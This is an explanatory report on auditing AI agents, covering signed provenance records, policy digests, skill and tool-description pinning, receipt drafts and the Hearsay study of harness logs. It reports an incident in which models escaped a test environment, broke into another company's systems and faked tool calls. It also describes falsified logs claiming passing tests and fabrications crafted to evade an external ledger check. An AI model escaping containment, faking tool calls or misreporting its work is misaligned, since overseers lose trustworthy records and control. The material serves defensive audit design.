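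| Model | Claude Opus 4.8, in a version dated 1 July 2026 |
| Tools | two built-in tools for reading and writing files, and one from an outside server, version 1.4.0 |
| Context artifacts | development guidelines and architecture guidelines, each with an address and a digest |
| Task | ticket FIN-3678 |
| Owner | ada@myorg.com |
| Reviewer | ada@myorg.com |

The owner and the reviewer are the same person, the developer who worked with the agent. An auditor who needs to confirm that a second person gave approval, as in ContextNest's governed mode, would have to compare the owner and reviewer fields.

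The format requires the harness version and the owner. The model version is optional, and so is the list of context artifacts, which are the policies and guidelines the agent was given. If the list is included, each entry must have either an address or the full text, but a digest is optional.

Even a complete entry may describe the wrong copy. The paper prints one of the three session logs. In it, the agent opens the development guidelines from a folder on the developer's computer, but the statement gives the address and digest of a copy in the company's registry. The log doesn't include the text the agent received, so if the developer's copy was out of date, the statement could still contain the digest of the current one. The log format has room for tool results, so the harness could record the guidelines there, or at least their digest.

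The paper also has a refund example similar to the shop's. A customer asks for a refund after 20 days, and the agent refuses under a 14-day policy. The statement includes the policy's digest, but the log shows only that the agent opened a file called "support-refund-policy.md". The best evidence that the agent had the right version is its reply, which mentions the 14-day window.

### When the file at the address changes

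Suppose the April guidelines allowed at most 100 orders a minute, and the agent set the limit at 500. In May somebody edits the same file to allow 500. In June an auditor opens the address in the statement, reads the new rule and concludes that the agent followed the guidelines. The signature is still valid, because it covers the address but not the text stored there.

| What the statement contains | What the auditor can learn in June |
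|---|---|
| the address only | the current rule |
| the address and a digest | that the text has changed, and the April rule if somebody kept a copy |
| the full text | the April rule |

Kainan and Hershman require the registry to keep session logs and statements unchanged, but their minimum requirements don't mention policies, so the company would have to archive those itself.

The list of context artifacts also covers the whole commit. If the guidelines changed between the first session and the third, both digests could appear in the list, and the auditor would have to work out from the logs which session had which version. Signed receipts for single decisions would avoid this problem.

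### A release gate that requires a digest

A release gate is an automatic check that a change must pass before the company merges or deploys it. Kainan and Hershman's gate works in four steps:

1. It gets the commit's identifier from the delivery system, not from the agent.
2. It looks up the statement with that subject.
3. It checks the signature against a list of authorized signers.
4. It fetches every listed log and compares the digests.

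The gate blocks the release if the statement is missing, the signature is invalid or a log doesn't match. None of these steps involves the guidelines, so a commit with no context artifacts would pass. The company would have to add a rule of its own, such as:

> Block the release unless the statement lists the development guidelines with the digest of a version approved for the date of the work.

The rule needs the company's list of approved versions, with their dates. If it compared the digest with the file now at the address, it would block a commit made under last week's guidelines. The rule also has to treat a missing digest as a failure. On GitHub, a required check that reports "skipped" counts as satisfied, so a badly written check could let through commits that have no evidence.

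Such a gate would stop work whose record is incomplete, but it can't establish that the model read the guidelines. Software that copied the approved digest from a settings file into every statement would always pass. Kainan and Hershman suggest also having a language model or similar program read the session logs, judge whether the agent followed the policies and had the required context, and sign its own statement. That check can only be as good as the logs, and the printed example doesn't contain the guidelines' text.

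### Skills that change after review

Many agents also load *skills*, which are folders of instructions for particular tasks. Developers often share these folders publicly. The harness puts each skill's name and a short description in the system prompt, and loads the full instructions later, if the agent decides it needs them. The agent may therefore load a different version from the one a reviewer approved.

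Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skill Evolution*, traced the histories of 7,959 skill files on GitHub. Developers had revised at least 40% of them, and 55% of the revisions changed a rule or procedure. Between January and March 2026, one skill for organizing notes gained a rule telling the agent to read a specific index file. The researchers gave 16 models a request that depended on this rule. The models followed it in none of 80 answers with the January version and in 43 of 80 with the March version.

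Across all the added rules tested, compliance rose by 41 percentage points on average. A typical user would probably see a smaller gain, because each test request was designed to need the rule and the prompt included the whole skill. When four agents could choose whether to load the skill, about half of the gain in required actions remained. Even so, an auditor who reads the wrong version of a skill could easily misjudge why an agent did something. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026), another study of skills on GitHub, describes verification as underdeveloped and recommends keeping traceable histories.

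### SIGIL: checking a skill as it loads

Shen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills*, propose a system called SIGIL that gives an agent only the exact skill that auditors approved. Every version gets an identifier:

skill ID = H(content ‖ developer ‖ previous version ‖ time)

H is a hash function and the bars again mean "joined end to end", so any edit to the skill produces a different identifier. A skill then goes through these steps:

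1. The developer submits the skill with a list of the tools and data it may use.
2. At least five auditors examine it and sign their verdicts. Auditors with a better record have more votes, and in the suggested setting the skill needs 60% of the votes cast.
3. The registry stores the approved skill or its digest, together with the audit report and a link to the previous version.
4. When the agent requests the skill, a program called the loader gets the record from the registry, verifies the content and the permissions, and only then adds the skill to the context.

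A revision has to pass a new audit, and agents keep getting the old version until it does, so the new rule in the note-organizing skill would not have reached them until it passed. If the harness also logged the skill's ID each time it loaded the skill, an auditor could look up both the text and its review.

To test the system, Shen and colleagues altered 50 harmless skills in five ways each. The loader blocked all 250 altered copies when they stood in for the approved files. This is what one would expect of a digest check, but it does show that the software works. They also submitted the altered copies as new versions, and the auditors rejected 95.1%. That figure measures the quality of the review, not of the digest check. (It is presumably an average of some kind, because no whole number out of 250 gives 95.1%.)

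The review matters because the loader will accept a harmful skill if the auditors approved it. In a test on 1,079 skills, a simplified committee of six scanning methods with one vote each approved 1.5% of the 779 malicious ones, or about a dozen. Scanners had helped label those skills, so the committee might do worse on an independent sample.

Loading a skill took between 52 and 158 milliseconds on average, depending on which of four databases or blockchains held the registry. Fetching the record took almost all of that time, and the local check never averaged more than half a millisecond. It would be harder to make every skill go through the loader, because AI providers would have to build the loader into their services. SIGIL also depends on attackers being unable to replace the loader and on honest auditors holding most of the votes.

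A company could get much of the benefit without a public committee by keeping a list of the digests it has approved and having its harness check each skill against that list. SLSA, a framework for securing the software supply chain, has a similar draft format for outside code, which ties each scan result or policy verdict to the file's digest and the time of the verdict. The time is useful because a scan can't check for attacks invented after it ran.

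### Tool descriptions under an unchanged name

Tool descriptions are harder to control because they often come from another company's server. Many agents connect to such servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and the harness fetches each server's current list of tools and descriptions. According to *ETDI* (2025), the software may request the user's approval when a tool first appears, and it recognizes the tool by name or identifier. If the server later changes the description but keeps the same name, the user may never be asked to approve the new description.

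In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined the public MCP registry as it stood in August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 36.4% had changed their description. In 370 cases, the server's address had moved to a different host while its name stayed the same. Kraishan believes most of these moves were routine, but points out that neither the registry nor the user's software can tell a routine move from a takeover.

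*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) used digests to follow the same registry for 89 days and found a much lower rate, with 3.3% of descriptions changing within 30 days. The two results are compatible because Kraishan's percentage leaves out servers with only one version and covers up to eleven months. Of all servers in the registry, about 15% had changed their description.

Both studies measured the registry's short summary of each server. The registry doesn't store the individual tool descriptions that the model reads, so neither study shows how often those descriptions change after a user approves them.

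A harness can detect such changes by *pinning*. When a user approves a tool, the harness stores a digest of its name, description and input format, and compares it with a new digest each time the server sends its list of tools. Suppose the shop approved a refund tool described as "Refunds an order. Check the refund policy first", and the server later drops the second sentence. The digests no longer match, so the harness can withhold the tool until somebody reviews the new text. If the harness also kept the old description, the reviewer can see what changed.

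Bharti recommends rechecking a registry description whenever its digest changes. Re-auditing only the 5% of servers that had changed most often in the past would take less work, but it would have caught only about a fifth of the later description changes among servers already in the registry. His digest comparisons produced 34 false alarms out of 781 because one program removed surrounding spaces before computing the digest and another didn't.

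Even if a tool's description is pinned, the server can still change what the tool does. Agentic Process Evidence also wouldn't show that a description had changed, because it lists tools by name and optional version number, without digests. A company could add the tool descriptions and any skills to the context artifacts, each with its digest, and have the release gate check them along with the guidelines.

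### What a valid signature leaves open

Kainan and Hershman write that a valid signature doesn't show that the claims in a statement are true, or that it includes every relevant fact. Their example accidentally illustrates the first point. The sessions took place in April 2026, but the model version is dated 1 July. The digest in the session log for the new file with the order limit is also the SHA-256 digest of an empty file. They label these values as illustrations, so the errors don't count against the design.

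An agent might also interfere with the record, so Kainan and Hershman want the log store and the signing key kept where none of the agent's tools can reach them. They cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. An independent review found faked tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The agents had exchanged messages through an internal installation of Artifactory, the same product that stores the logs in the paper's examples, so the choice of registry matters less than who can write to it.

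A missing session is harder to detect than a missing statement. If a fourth session contributed to the commit but ran in a program that wasn't connected to the logging software, the statement would list only three logs and still pass the gate. Older formats have a similar weakness. SLSA, for example, includes a list of the materials used to build a program, but describes the list's completeness as "best effort".

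The logs do allow a partial check. They can include the digest of each file after the agent writes it, and a gate could compare those digests with the files in the commit. If a file matches none of them, something outside the logged sessions changed it, perhaps a developer making a small correction by hand or an unlogged agent. The comparison would still miss a session that planned the change without writing any files.

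## Signed receipts for single decisions

A signed statement for a whole commit can list two versions of the same guidelines without showing which one applied when. A *receipt* avoids this because it covers a single decision. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) proposes a receipt format called Acta, which reached version 03 in August 2026. Farley works at ScopeBlind, which makes software for issuing and checking such receipts.

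The receipts come from a *gate*, a program between an agent and its tools. When the agent requests a tool, the gate checks the request against a policy, records whether it allows the request, and signs a receipt. Farley designed Acta mainly for tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol. A gate in that position receives the tool calls but not the model's prompt.

### A receipt for the refund

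Suppose the shop had put a gate in front of its refund tool, and on 3 June the gate still had version 3 of the refund policy. Its receipt for the 20-day refund might contain the following, where P3 stands for the digest of the gate's policy:

| Field | Value | Required |
|---|---|---|
| type | protectmcp:decision | yes |
| issued_at | 3 June, 14:05 UTC | yes |
| issuer_id | identifier of the gate's key | yes |
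| tool_name | issue_refund | yes |
| decision | allow | yes |
| reason | within_return_period | no |
| policy_digest | P3 | no |
| payload_digest | digest and size of the request to the refund tool | no |
| session_id | ses_41c | no |
| previousReceiptHash | digest of the receipt before | no |
| signature | algorithm, key identifier and signature value | yes |

A receipt with only the required fields would be valid, but an investigator would learn from it only that the gate allowed some refund at 14:05. It would identify neither the order nor the policy. Farley bans raw prompts and tool arguments from receipts, so the order number can't appear in plain text. The payload digest can link the receipt to an order, provided the shop keeps the request itself. (The format also lets this field include the first 256 characters of the data as a preview. For a refund request, that would probably reveal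 the order number, so the shop should leave the preview out.)

The policy digest is the only one of these fields that identifies a specific text. The reason code would be the same under a 14-day rule and a 30-day rule. The shop could add a field containing "refund-policy-v3" to name the policy, but somebody could then edit the text without changing the name.

The word "allow" records only that the gate permitted the refund, since the refund tool might have failed afterward. To record the payment, the gate has to issue another receipt after the tool returns.

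An auditor also needs the gate's public key from a source other than the receipt. Anyone can create a key pair, sign a false receipt and enclose the matching public key. Farley considers a signature checked against an enclosed key worse than no signature, because it gives false assurance.

### One fixed form of bytes

Acta receipts use JSON, a common text format for named values. These two lines contain the same data:

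```
{"decision":"allow","tool_name":"issue_refund"}
{ "tool_name": "issue_refund", "decision": "allow" }
```

However, a signature covers bytes, and the two lines have different bytes. If the gate signed the first line and a database later returned the second, a genuine receipt would fail the check.

Acta therefore uses the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, which sorts the names, removes optional spaces and writes each number in one way, so that 99.50 becomes 99.5. The gate converts the data to this form and signs the result. The auditor repeats the conversion before checking the signature, so the check still works if the database has rearranged the receipt.

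Both sides also have to convert the same part of the receipt to bytes. Acta allows two layouts. In the newer one, the signature covers an inner block called the payload, while in the older one it covers everything except the signature itself. An auditor who applies the wrong rule will reject genuine receipts. Omitting a field also produces different bytes from setting it to "null".

Such details are easy to get wrong, even when writing the specification. In version 01, one passage had the gate sign the converted bytes and another had it sign their hash. Michael Msebenzi, who reviewed version 02, built an independent verifier and found that the draft was still inconsistent about what the signature covered. Farley corrected this in version 03. Farley posted version 01 in April and version 02 in June, so the draft is changing quickly and the shop should note which version its gate follows.

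### What the policy digest covers

Version 03 also fixes how the gate computes the policy digest:

1. It hashes each policy file separately.
2. It lists the file names and their digests in order, together with the name of the program that evaluates the rules.
3. It converts this list to the fixed form and hashes it.

Hashing the joined files would be simpler but ambiguous, because "ab" followed by "c" gives the same text as "a" followed by "bc". With the method used here, renaming a file changes the digest even if every rule stays the same. P3 would also differ from D3, the plain digest of the shop's written policy, so an auditor can't compare the two directly.

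They would probably cover different texts anyway. The model reads the refund policy in English, while the gate needs rules that a program can evaluate, written in a language such as Amazon's Cedar. Somebody at the shop has to translate "14 days" into code, and updating one copy doesn't update the other.

A gate with a correct version 4 would have refused the 20-day refund whatever the model had read, which is better than recording the mistake. But a receipt with P3 shows which policy the gate had, not which one the model had, so it isn't enough to tell the three refund histories apart.

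The shop could add the missing digest through Acta's optional "evidence" field, which holds the grounds for a decision and lets companies define their own kinds of evidence. The harness could compute and sign a digest of the refund policy in the prompt, and the gate could include it in the receipt. Farley accepts such evidence as independent only if its signer is outside the gate's control and the auditor obtained the signer's key separately. A harness run by the same shop may not meet those conditions, but its signed digest would still be more useful than an empty field.

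### Agent Audit Trail and Verifiable Agent Conversations

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), one of two other drafts on similar subjects, defines a chain of records for everything an agent does in a session. Version 01 dates from August 2026. Every record has twelve required fields, including the agent's version, the action, the outcome and the digest of the previous record. None of the required fields identifies a policy or the text given to the model.

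One optional field holds a digest of "the input provided to the agent for this action", although the draft leaves open whether this means the customer's message or the whole prompt. Another holds a digest of the action's full content, including input, output and reasoning. The records may not contain the raw input or output.

The policy_ref field names the policy behind a decision. In Sharif's example, an agent transfers £500 after approving the payment under "payment-policy-v3.2". The approval record includes a digest of the agent's reasoning but no digest of the policy or the input, so an auditor would have to trust that nobody had edited version 3.2 since. The session's first record includes a digest of the agent's configuration, but the draft doesn't specify whether the configuration includes policies.

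Sharif is stricter than Farley about timing. For systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, Sharif's draft requires one record before the agent moves any money and another afterwards. The draft is not a reliable guide to the Act, though. Its checklist matches the "reference database" in Article 12 to the agent and model identifiers, neither of which identifies a database. It also gives August 2026 as the date when the Act fully applies, although the EU had already postponed the logging duty.

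*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) describes a format that keeps much more. Version 00, from February 2026, stores a whole session in a signed envelope, with messages, tool calls, tool results and any available reasoning in full. If the shop's agent fetched the refund policy with a tool, the record would contain the policy's text. The format has no specific entry type for a policy in the system prompt. The harness could record it as a system event or in an extra field, but the format doesn't require either.

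Even a complete record in this format might not distinguish the broken rule from the cut text, because it shows what entered the session but not necessarily what the harness sent to the model at each step. Birkholz and colleagues want software to sign a record only at the end of a conversation or at set checkpoints, and acknowledge that a signature can't reveal changes made before signing.

| Draft | Context | Policy | Action and result |
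|---|---|---|---|
| Acta | optional digests | optional digest of the gate's policy | tool and decision; the result needs another receipt |
| Agent Audit Trail | optional digest of the input | optional name | action and outcome, with digests of tool requests and replies |
| Verifiable Agent Conversations | messages and tool results in full | full text, if it arrived in one of these | in full |

The records that Birkholz and colleagues describe would contain customers' messages and perhaps passwords, so the shop should store them separately from its receipts and delete them sooner, as with the CVs in the hiring case.

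All three are Internet-Drafts, which are proposals, not standards. Anybody can submit one to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Each draft expires after at most six months and carries a notice that people should cite it only as work in progress. The IETF's website listed earlier versions of Farley's and Sharif's drafts as individual submissions outside any publication stream. Birkholz and colleagues' draft expired on 29 August 2026. No newer version of any of the three seems to have appeared by the autumn, although a separate draft on the IETF website builds on the expired one.

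The IETF has not yet taken up the subject more broadly either. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested a session on auditing agents, which the IETF declined on 6 July. Acta is supported by the most software, but eight of the eleven implementations Farley lists come from Farley's own company or project. A company that adopts any of these formats now will probably have to convert its records later.

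### Saving the receipt before the agent acts

Even a complete receipt is useless if a crash erases it. Suppose the gate allows the refund before saving the receipt. The refund tool pays the customer, and then the machine loses power while the receipt is still in memory. The bank has a record of the payment, but the shop has no receipt for the decision.

Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, shows that no design can avoid this trade-off. A system can always lose the evidence if it answers before saving, but saving first makes the caller wait. Beshane's prototype, RuntimeGuard-AI V2, lets the caller choose the order and includes a signed true-or-false field, "durable", in every receipt. None of the three Internet-Drafts defines such a field.

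Beshane measured the cost on a computer with an Apple M4 Pro chip, using four parallel threads and prompts of 2,048 bytes. The figures are medians over 20 runs of 1,000 requests:

| Mode | What has happened before the answer | Median wait | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy check only | no record | under 0.001 ms | 1,717,597 |
| Buffered, durable = false | the operating system has the record, perhaps only in memory | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
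| Data sync, durable = true | the operating system reports that the data is saved | 16.0 ms | 240 |
| Full sync, durable = true | the same, including the file's own details | 16.0 ms | 244 |

The system was more than 110 times slower when it waited for the disk than when it buffered records. Extra threads didn't help, because the prototype saves records one at a time to keep them in order. With eight threads, it still handled about 243 requests a second, and the median wait rose to 32 milliseconds.

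For the shop, this slowdown is trivial. At 240 refunds a second, one machine could handle over 20 million a day, and customers won't notice an extra 16 milliseconds while waiting for a language model. The shop should therefore save every refund receipt before it pays. A company that puts one gate in front of thousands of agents might reasonably use the slower mode for payments and deletions, and buffer the receipts for harmless reads.

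The prototype also has strict rules for restarting after a crash, and Beshane's tests cover these situations:

- **The last record is incomplete.** The software removes it. In the two durable modes nobody had received an answer based on that record, so no refund could have depended on it.
- **A complete record is damaged.** The software refuses to open the log.
- **A number is missing from the sequence.** It refuses again, even if all the remaining records are intact.
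- **The agent repeats a request after a crash.** It returns the original decision and receipt without adding a second record. If the agent reuses the request's identifier with different content, the software rejects it.

Checking and reading back a log of 100,000 records took just under a second. The tests are encouraging, but Beshane doesn't report cutting the power to a real machine. The durable modes also depend on the disk having actually saved the data it reports as saved.

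Even with the receipt saved first, if the power fails before the shop pays, the shop will have a receipt for a refund that never happened. The receipt records only permission, so the shop can check with the bank to find out whether the refund was paid. It should do this before trying again, because the prototype prevents a duplicate record but not a duplicate payment.

A durable receipt is also stored on only one machine. If somebody restores yesterday's backup, today's receipts are lost and the older log still passes every check. The gate could immediately send a copy of each receipt to the shop's auditor, who could then demand the matching record and detect if it was missing from the log.

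### Replaying the refund under the old policy

If the receipt survives, an auditor can give the same request to the gate again. VeriWeave Govern, the system by Mohsenzadegan and colleagues, supports this by tying every old request to the digest of the policy the gate used at the time. A replay gives the same decision, reasons and matching rules, because the gate decides by applying fixed rules, without a language model.

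For the refund, the choice of policy changes the question. Suppose the auditor does this in December, after the shop has gone back to 30 days:

| Policy used in the replay | Result | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|---|
| version 3, as in the receipt | allow | the gate applied its own rules correctly |
| version 4, in force on 3 June | deny | the shop should not have paid |
| the policy in December | allow | the shop would pay in the same situation now |

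The first replay reconstructs what happened, and the second tests whether the decision was right. The third is useful mainly for planning. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues suggest running old cases against a new policy before it goes live to see which decisions would change.

Acta's rules could lead an auditor to the wrong row. Farley requires a verifier that checks the policy to compare the receipt's digest with the policy currently in force. This check makes sense for a receipt that an agent presents as permission today, but an auditor using it in December would learn nothing about 3 June. Farley exempts receipts under audit from a suggested 24-hour age limit, and the policy comparison needs a similar exception.

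The replay also has to use the date of the original decision. The customer bought the item on 14 May, so if the gate used the December date, the purchase would be more than 200 days old and all three policies would refuse the refund. The shop also needs to keep the purchase date and the rest of the request, because an Acta receipt contains at most a digest of them.

In VeriWeave Govern's tests, the version without historical replay wrongly allowed 6.7% of cases, while the complete system wrongly allowed none. The cases were artificial and deliberately included policy changes, so a company that rarely changes its rules would probably see a smaller effect.

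A replay also has to separate the date a rule became known from the date it began to apply. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues built test scenarios from EU and Austrian law as published on 17 August 2026. The postponed AI Act rules for Annex III uses were public by then, but a scenario set before their application date doesn't count as a breach of them. A policy digest contains neither date, and Acta's format for publishing a policy records only when the shop generated the published copy. The auditor therefore still needs the shop's list of versions and their in-force dates.

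### When nobody kept the text

If the shop has overwritten version 3, the auditor can't replay the refund under that version, even though the receipt still contains P3 and a valid signature.

He and Yu (2026), in *The Cognitive Continuity Test*, set out a sensible way to report this. Their test checks whether a change to an agent's memory or beliefs followed the policy of the time, and it begins by looking up that policy by its digest. The lookup has three possible results:

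- PASS, if it finds the text and the digest matches
- FAIL, if it finds a text but the digest or version contradicts the reference
- UNKNOWN, if it can't find the text

If the policy is unknown, the whole test is undecided unless another check has found a definite violation. He and Yu also insist that later amendments don't change the judgement of an old case. They have specified the policy lookup but not yet built it.

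The shop's auditor would report UNKNOWN. The digest of the gate's version 4 doesn't match P3, so the gate wasn't using those exact files on 3 June. It might have had a 30-day rule, a 21-day rule or version 4 under another file name. Treating the missing text as a violation would be unfair to the shop, but treating the valid signature as a pass would be worse. If the archive had a file labelled P3 with a different digest, the auditor would report FAIL and should ask who had changed or mislabelled the file.

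The auditor might still recover the text by guessing. The auditor could take version 4 of the gate's rules, change 14 to 30, keep the file names and recompute the digest. If the new digest is P3, the edited text is the missing policy. The attempt would fail if the missing policy also had an extra space or a reworded comment.

Acta offers a better safeguard by letting a company publish each policy at a web address that includes the policy's digest, so new versions don't replace old ones. But publication is optional, and Farley sets no minimum period for keeping the texts. Sharif recommends keeping the records of high-risk systems for at least 12 months, but doesn't extend this to the policies identified in those records.

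The shop could close this gap by having the gate refuse to load a policy until the archive has returned the exact files for its digest. The shop should keep those files at least as long as any receipt that refers to them.

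## Hearsay: testing logs that agent software writes about itself

An archive of old policies helps only if the log correctly identifies the policy the model received, and in most systems the harness writes that log about itself. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests how much someone who wasn't present can learn from such a log. The name comes from the legal rule that a party can't prove a claim with its own out-of-court statement.

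They had five open-source harnesses work on fourteen programming tasks. Developers normally supervise three of the harnesses (Aider, Cline and opencode), while SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent run unattended. Eight tasks reproduce faults from production incidents, such as a "dry run" option that changes data anyway. The other six are bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a public test set drawn from real software projects. Each harness tried each task twice, for at most seven minutes, and Dai and colleagues then repeated the experiment with models from other companies:

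| Set of runs | Model behind the agent | Harnesses | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | Claude Sonnet 5 | all five | 140 |
| Second | DeepSeek V4 Pro | all five | 140 |
| Third | GPT-5.5 | Aider, SWE-agent, mini-swe-agent | 84 |

A sandbox around each harness kept a separate record of model calls, processes and files, which they could compare with the harness's own.

### A survey of sixteen frameworks

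Dai and colleagues also searched the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, for a log that an outsider could check against something the framework itself had not written. Claude Sonnet 5 did the searching and had to quote a file and line for every score. The majority of three separate readings decided the result.

None of the sixteen had such a log. Three (Cline, moatless-tools and deepseek-harness) came partway, with an audit log that they only add to, but a reader would have to trust the software that wrote it. Each of fourteen of the sixteen kept no lasting record of a session, or rewrote or deleted its session records in normal use.

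The finding depends on models reading code. A DeepSeek model repeated the search and also found no such log. Human annotators didn't check this finding. On the features they did check, they agreed with Claude on 26 of 33 scores, just under Dai and colleagues' 80% target. The sample leaves out Claude Code, whose source isn't public, and includes four projects with almost no activity in the previous year.

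### A false record with a valid hash chain

To see what a hash chain would catch, Dai and colleagues modified Aider so that it falsified its own log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's first reply. In another 14 it added a closing paragraph the model never wrote, claiming that the agent had rerun the whole test suite and every test had passed.

The harness's hash chain verified on all 28 runs, even though these entries were false when the harness wrote them. A hash chain protects entries only after they are written.

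Claude Sonnet 5 read the 14 records with the invented paragraph and explained what had happened. It quoted the paragraph every time as something the agent had reported. When asked directly whether each record was faithful, it rejected all 14. But it also rejected 5 of 13 faithful records, and it caught only 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply.

### Tool calls missing from SWE-agent's records

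Unmodified SWE-agent saved incomplete records. In its 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the model requested 412 tool calls, and 37 (9%) are missing from the saved records. At least one call is missing in 19 of the runs.

SWE-agent accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model sent several together, SWE-agent discarded them and prompted it again, which accounts for 21 of the missing calls. Another 14 included a timeout setting that SWE-agent doesn't allow, and two remain unexplained. The model received the rejection messages in its next prompt, but SWE-agent saved neither the calls nor the rejections.

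Since SWE-agent refused these calls, the gaps probably made little difference to the finished code. But they would matter to an investigator who wants to know what an agent tried to do. If the shop's agent requested a refund of ten times the purchase price, was refused, and then requested the correct amount, a log like this would contain only the second request.

Dai and colleagues checked 395 unaltered records in all, including 30 from runs with a smaller Claude model. In 33 of them, the harness had dropped something the model produced or attributed text to the wrong speaker. SWE-agent wrote 31 of those. (This count uses a stricter test, which picks up 15 of the 19 runs with missing calls.)

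### What readers can learn from a log

Three models read the harness's records from the primary runs and tried to name the fault the agent had been fixing. They also received two files from the benchmark: the failing test's output from before the run and the final change to the code. Three models, including a DeepSeek model that was also one of the readers, graded the answers by majority vote.

The readers had to quote passages in support of their answers. A program then found each passage and labelled it by who had written it:

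- the agent's own words
- output that the harness recorded, such as the result of a command
- text written outside the harness, which here meant the two benchmark files

In one record, for example, a command's output lists a test file as unchanged, and the agent then writes "All checks pass". Only the command's output counts as support beyond the agent's word, however confident the agent's statement sounds.

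| Reader | Named the fault | Citations with support beyond the agent's word, by the reader's own account | The same, by the program | Citations of text from outside the harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 87% | 69% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 96% | 41% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 94% | 48% | 16% |

The logs are clearly useful for diagnosis. With only the final code, the same models named the fault in 17%, 14% and 3% of runs. A majority of human readers also named the fault in 11 of 14 runs. But all three models overrated their evidence, Gemini by 55 percentage points. This may not matter to an engineer fixing a bug, who can test the fix, but a dispute about a past action is often about whether the agent's own account is true.

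The last column is low partly because the readers had only two outside files to cite. Claude's share rose to 29% on the third set, where the harness's logs were shorter. The figures in the second column also depend on the marking, and the strictest marker alone would have given 72%, 49% and 59%.

Readers were much worse at noticing tampering. Dai and colleagues took 115 records from the primary runs and deleted, rewrote or invented an entry in a copy of each. Each model saw the altered and the clean copy in separate sessions. Twenty people did the same task, with three verdicts on every copy and no one seeing both copies of a record. The last column below is a calculation from these rates, for an auditor whose records include one altered copy in every ten:

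| Reader | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged | Share of flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.7% | 5.2% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 41.7% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.7% | 20.0% | 21% |
| Human panel | 36.5% | 9.6% | 30% |

Gemini caught the most alterations because it flagged nearly every record, so an auditor who checked everything it flagged would spend most of the time on honest records. DeepSeek had particular trouble with omissions, flagging 22% of the records with a missing entry and 20% of the clean ones. Claude's detection rate may be a little low, because Dai and colleagues refined the alterations until Claude couldn't reliably pick out the false copy when shown both side by side.

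### A ledger outside the harness

Dai and colleagues propose giving the auditor something to compare the log with. Any harness has to call the model and act on its surroundings, so they record both from outside:

1. All traffic between harness and model passes through a *proxy*, a relay program, which logs each request and each reply.
2. The sandbox logs every process that starts and every file that changes.
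3. A small program copies the harness's own log as it grows, so that any later edit will show.
4. All of this goes into a *ledger* that the harness can't write to. The ledger has a hash chain, and a public service timestamps its latest entry.

A program then compares the ledger and the harness's log in both directions. The first check looks for omissions, which are messages in the ledger but not in the log. The second looks for inventions or rewrites, which are messages in the log that never passed through the proxy. On the falsified Aider runs, the first check found all 14 missing replies and the second found all 14 invented paragraphs.

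Dai and colleagues then tried the checks on altered copies of ordinary records. They had written the rules on the primary runs, so the later tests in this table come closer to an auditor's position:

| Test | Alterations reported | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Primary runs, with rules written on these records | 98 of 115 | not comparable, because the checks could see the originals |
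| Held-out records from the second set | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Third set, with every rule fixed before the first run | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Cline and opencode with GPT-5.5, added later under the same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The third set is the best evidence, because Dai and colleagues could no longer adjust anything when they tested it. On the held-out records, the checks raised only one false alarm, but that result depends on exemptions, some of which were written after reading those records. With only the exemptions named beforehand, the checks would have flagged 37 of the 115 records. Most of these flags came from the last tool output of a run, which the harness logs but never sends back to the model. On the third set, the first check reported missing messages in 15 of the 84 clean records, but these were tool calls that SWE-agent had dropped, so the reports were correct.

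When Dai and colleagues compared 199 clean records with the ledger of a different task, the reverse check flagged every one, so the rules were not simply too lenient to flag anything.

The scoring script fixed in advance would give a total of 47 of 56 instead of 52, because it couldn't properly read opencode's database export and found only 3 of the 8 omissions there. Dai and colleagues found all 8 after decoding the export.

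### What the checks missed

One of the two misses on the third set was an omission. The other was a change from "FAILED" to "PASSED" in a run's last tool output, which never crossed the proxy. The sandbox would have logged the test's exit code, a number a program returns to report success or failure, but not the output's text.

Dai and colleagues then gave a DeepSeek model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger entries, and had it try to insert one fabrication into each of 100 records. The check caught all 65 attempts that used newly written text. It missed the other 35, which reused a genuine sentence from the same record, because it tested only whether the model had ever produced that sentence. A record could therefore show an agent repeating an earlier, truthful report that "all tests pass" after a later change had broken the tests. A stricter version, which lets each logged message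 match only once, caught all 50 attempts in the second round. It also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean Cline records, while the original rule had flagged none.

A harness can also mislead the model. In 14 runs of mini-swe-agent, Dai and colleagues changed the output of a failing test into a pass before either the model or the log received it. In 11 of these runs, the false result then went through the proxy in the next request, so the log and the model side of the ledger agreed. The exit codes exposed all 11, with no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs.

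In two of the 14 runs, the agent finished without fixing the fault. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly reported this from the harness's log alone. When it was also given the ledger, it wrongly reported both faults as fixed, presumably because the ledger seemed to independently confirm the false pass. A company that gives a reader a ledger should explain that the proxy confirms only what passed between the harness and the model.

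The ledger didn't help the readers diagnose the fault on the primary runs either. They named it about as often with the ledger (89%, 72% and 80%), though they cited more text from outside the harness. Most of the ledger's value therefore comes from the mechanical comparison.

### Capturing the exact prompt

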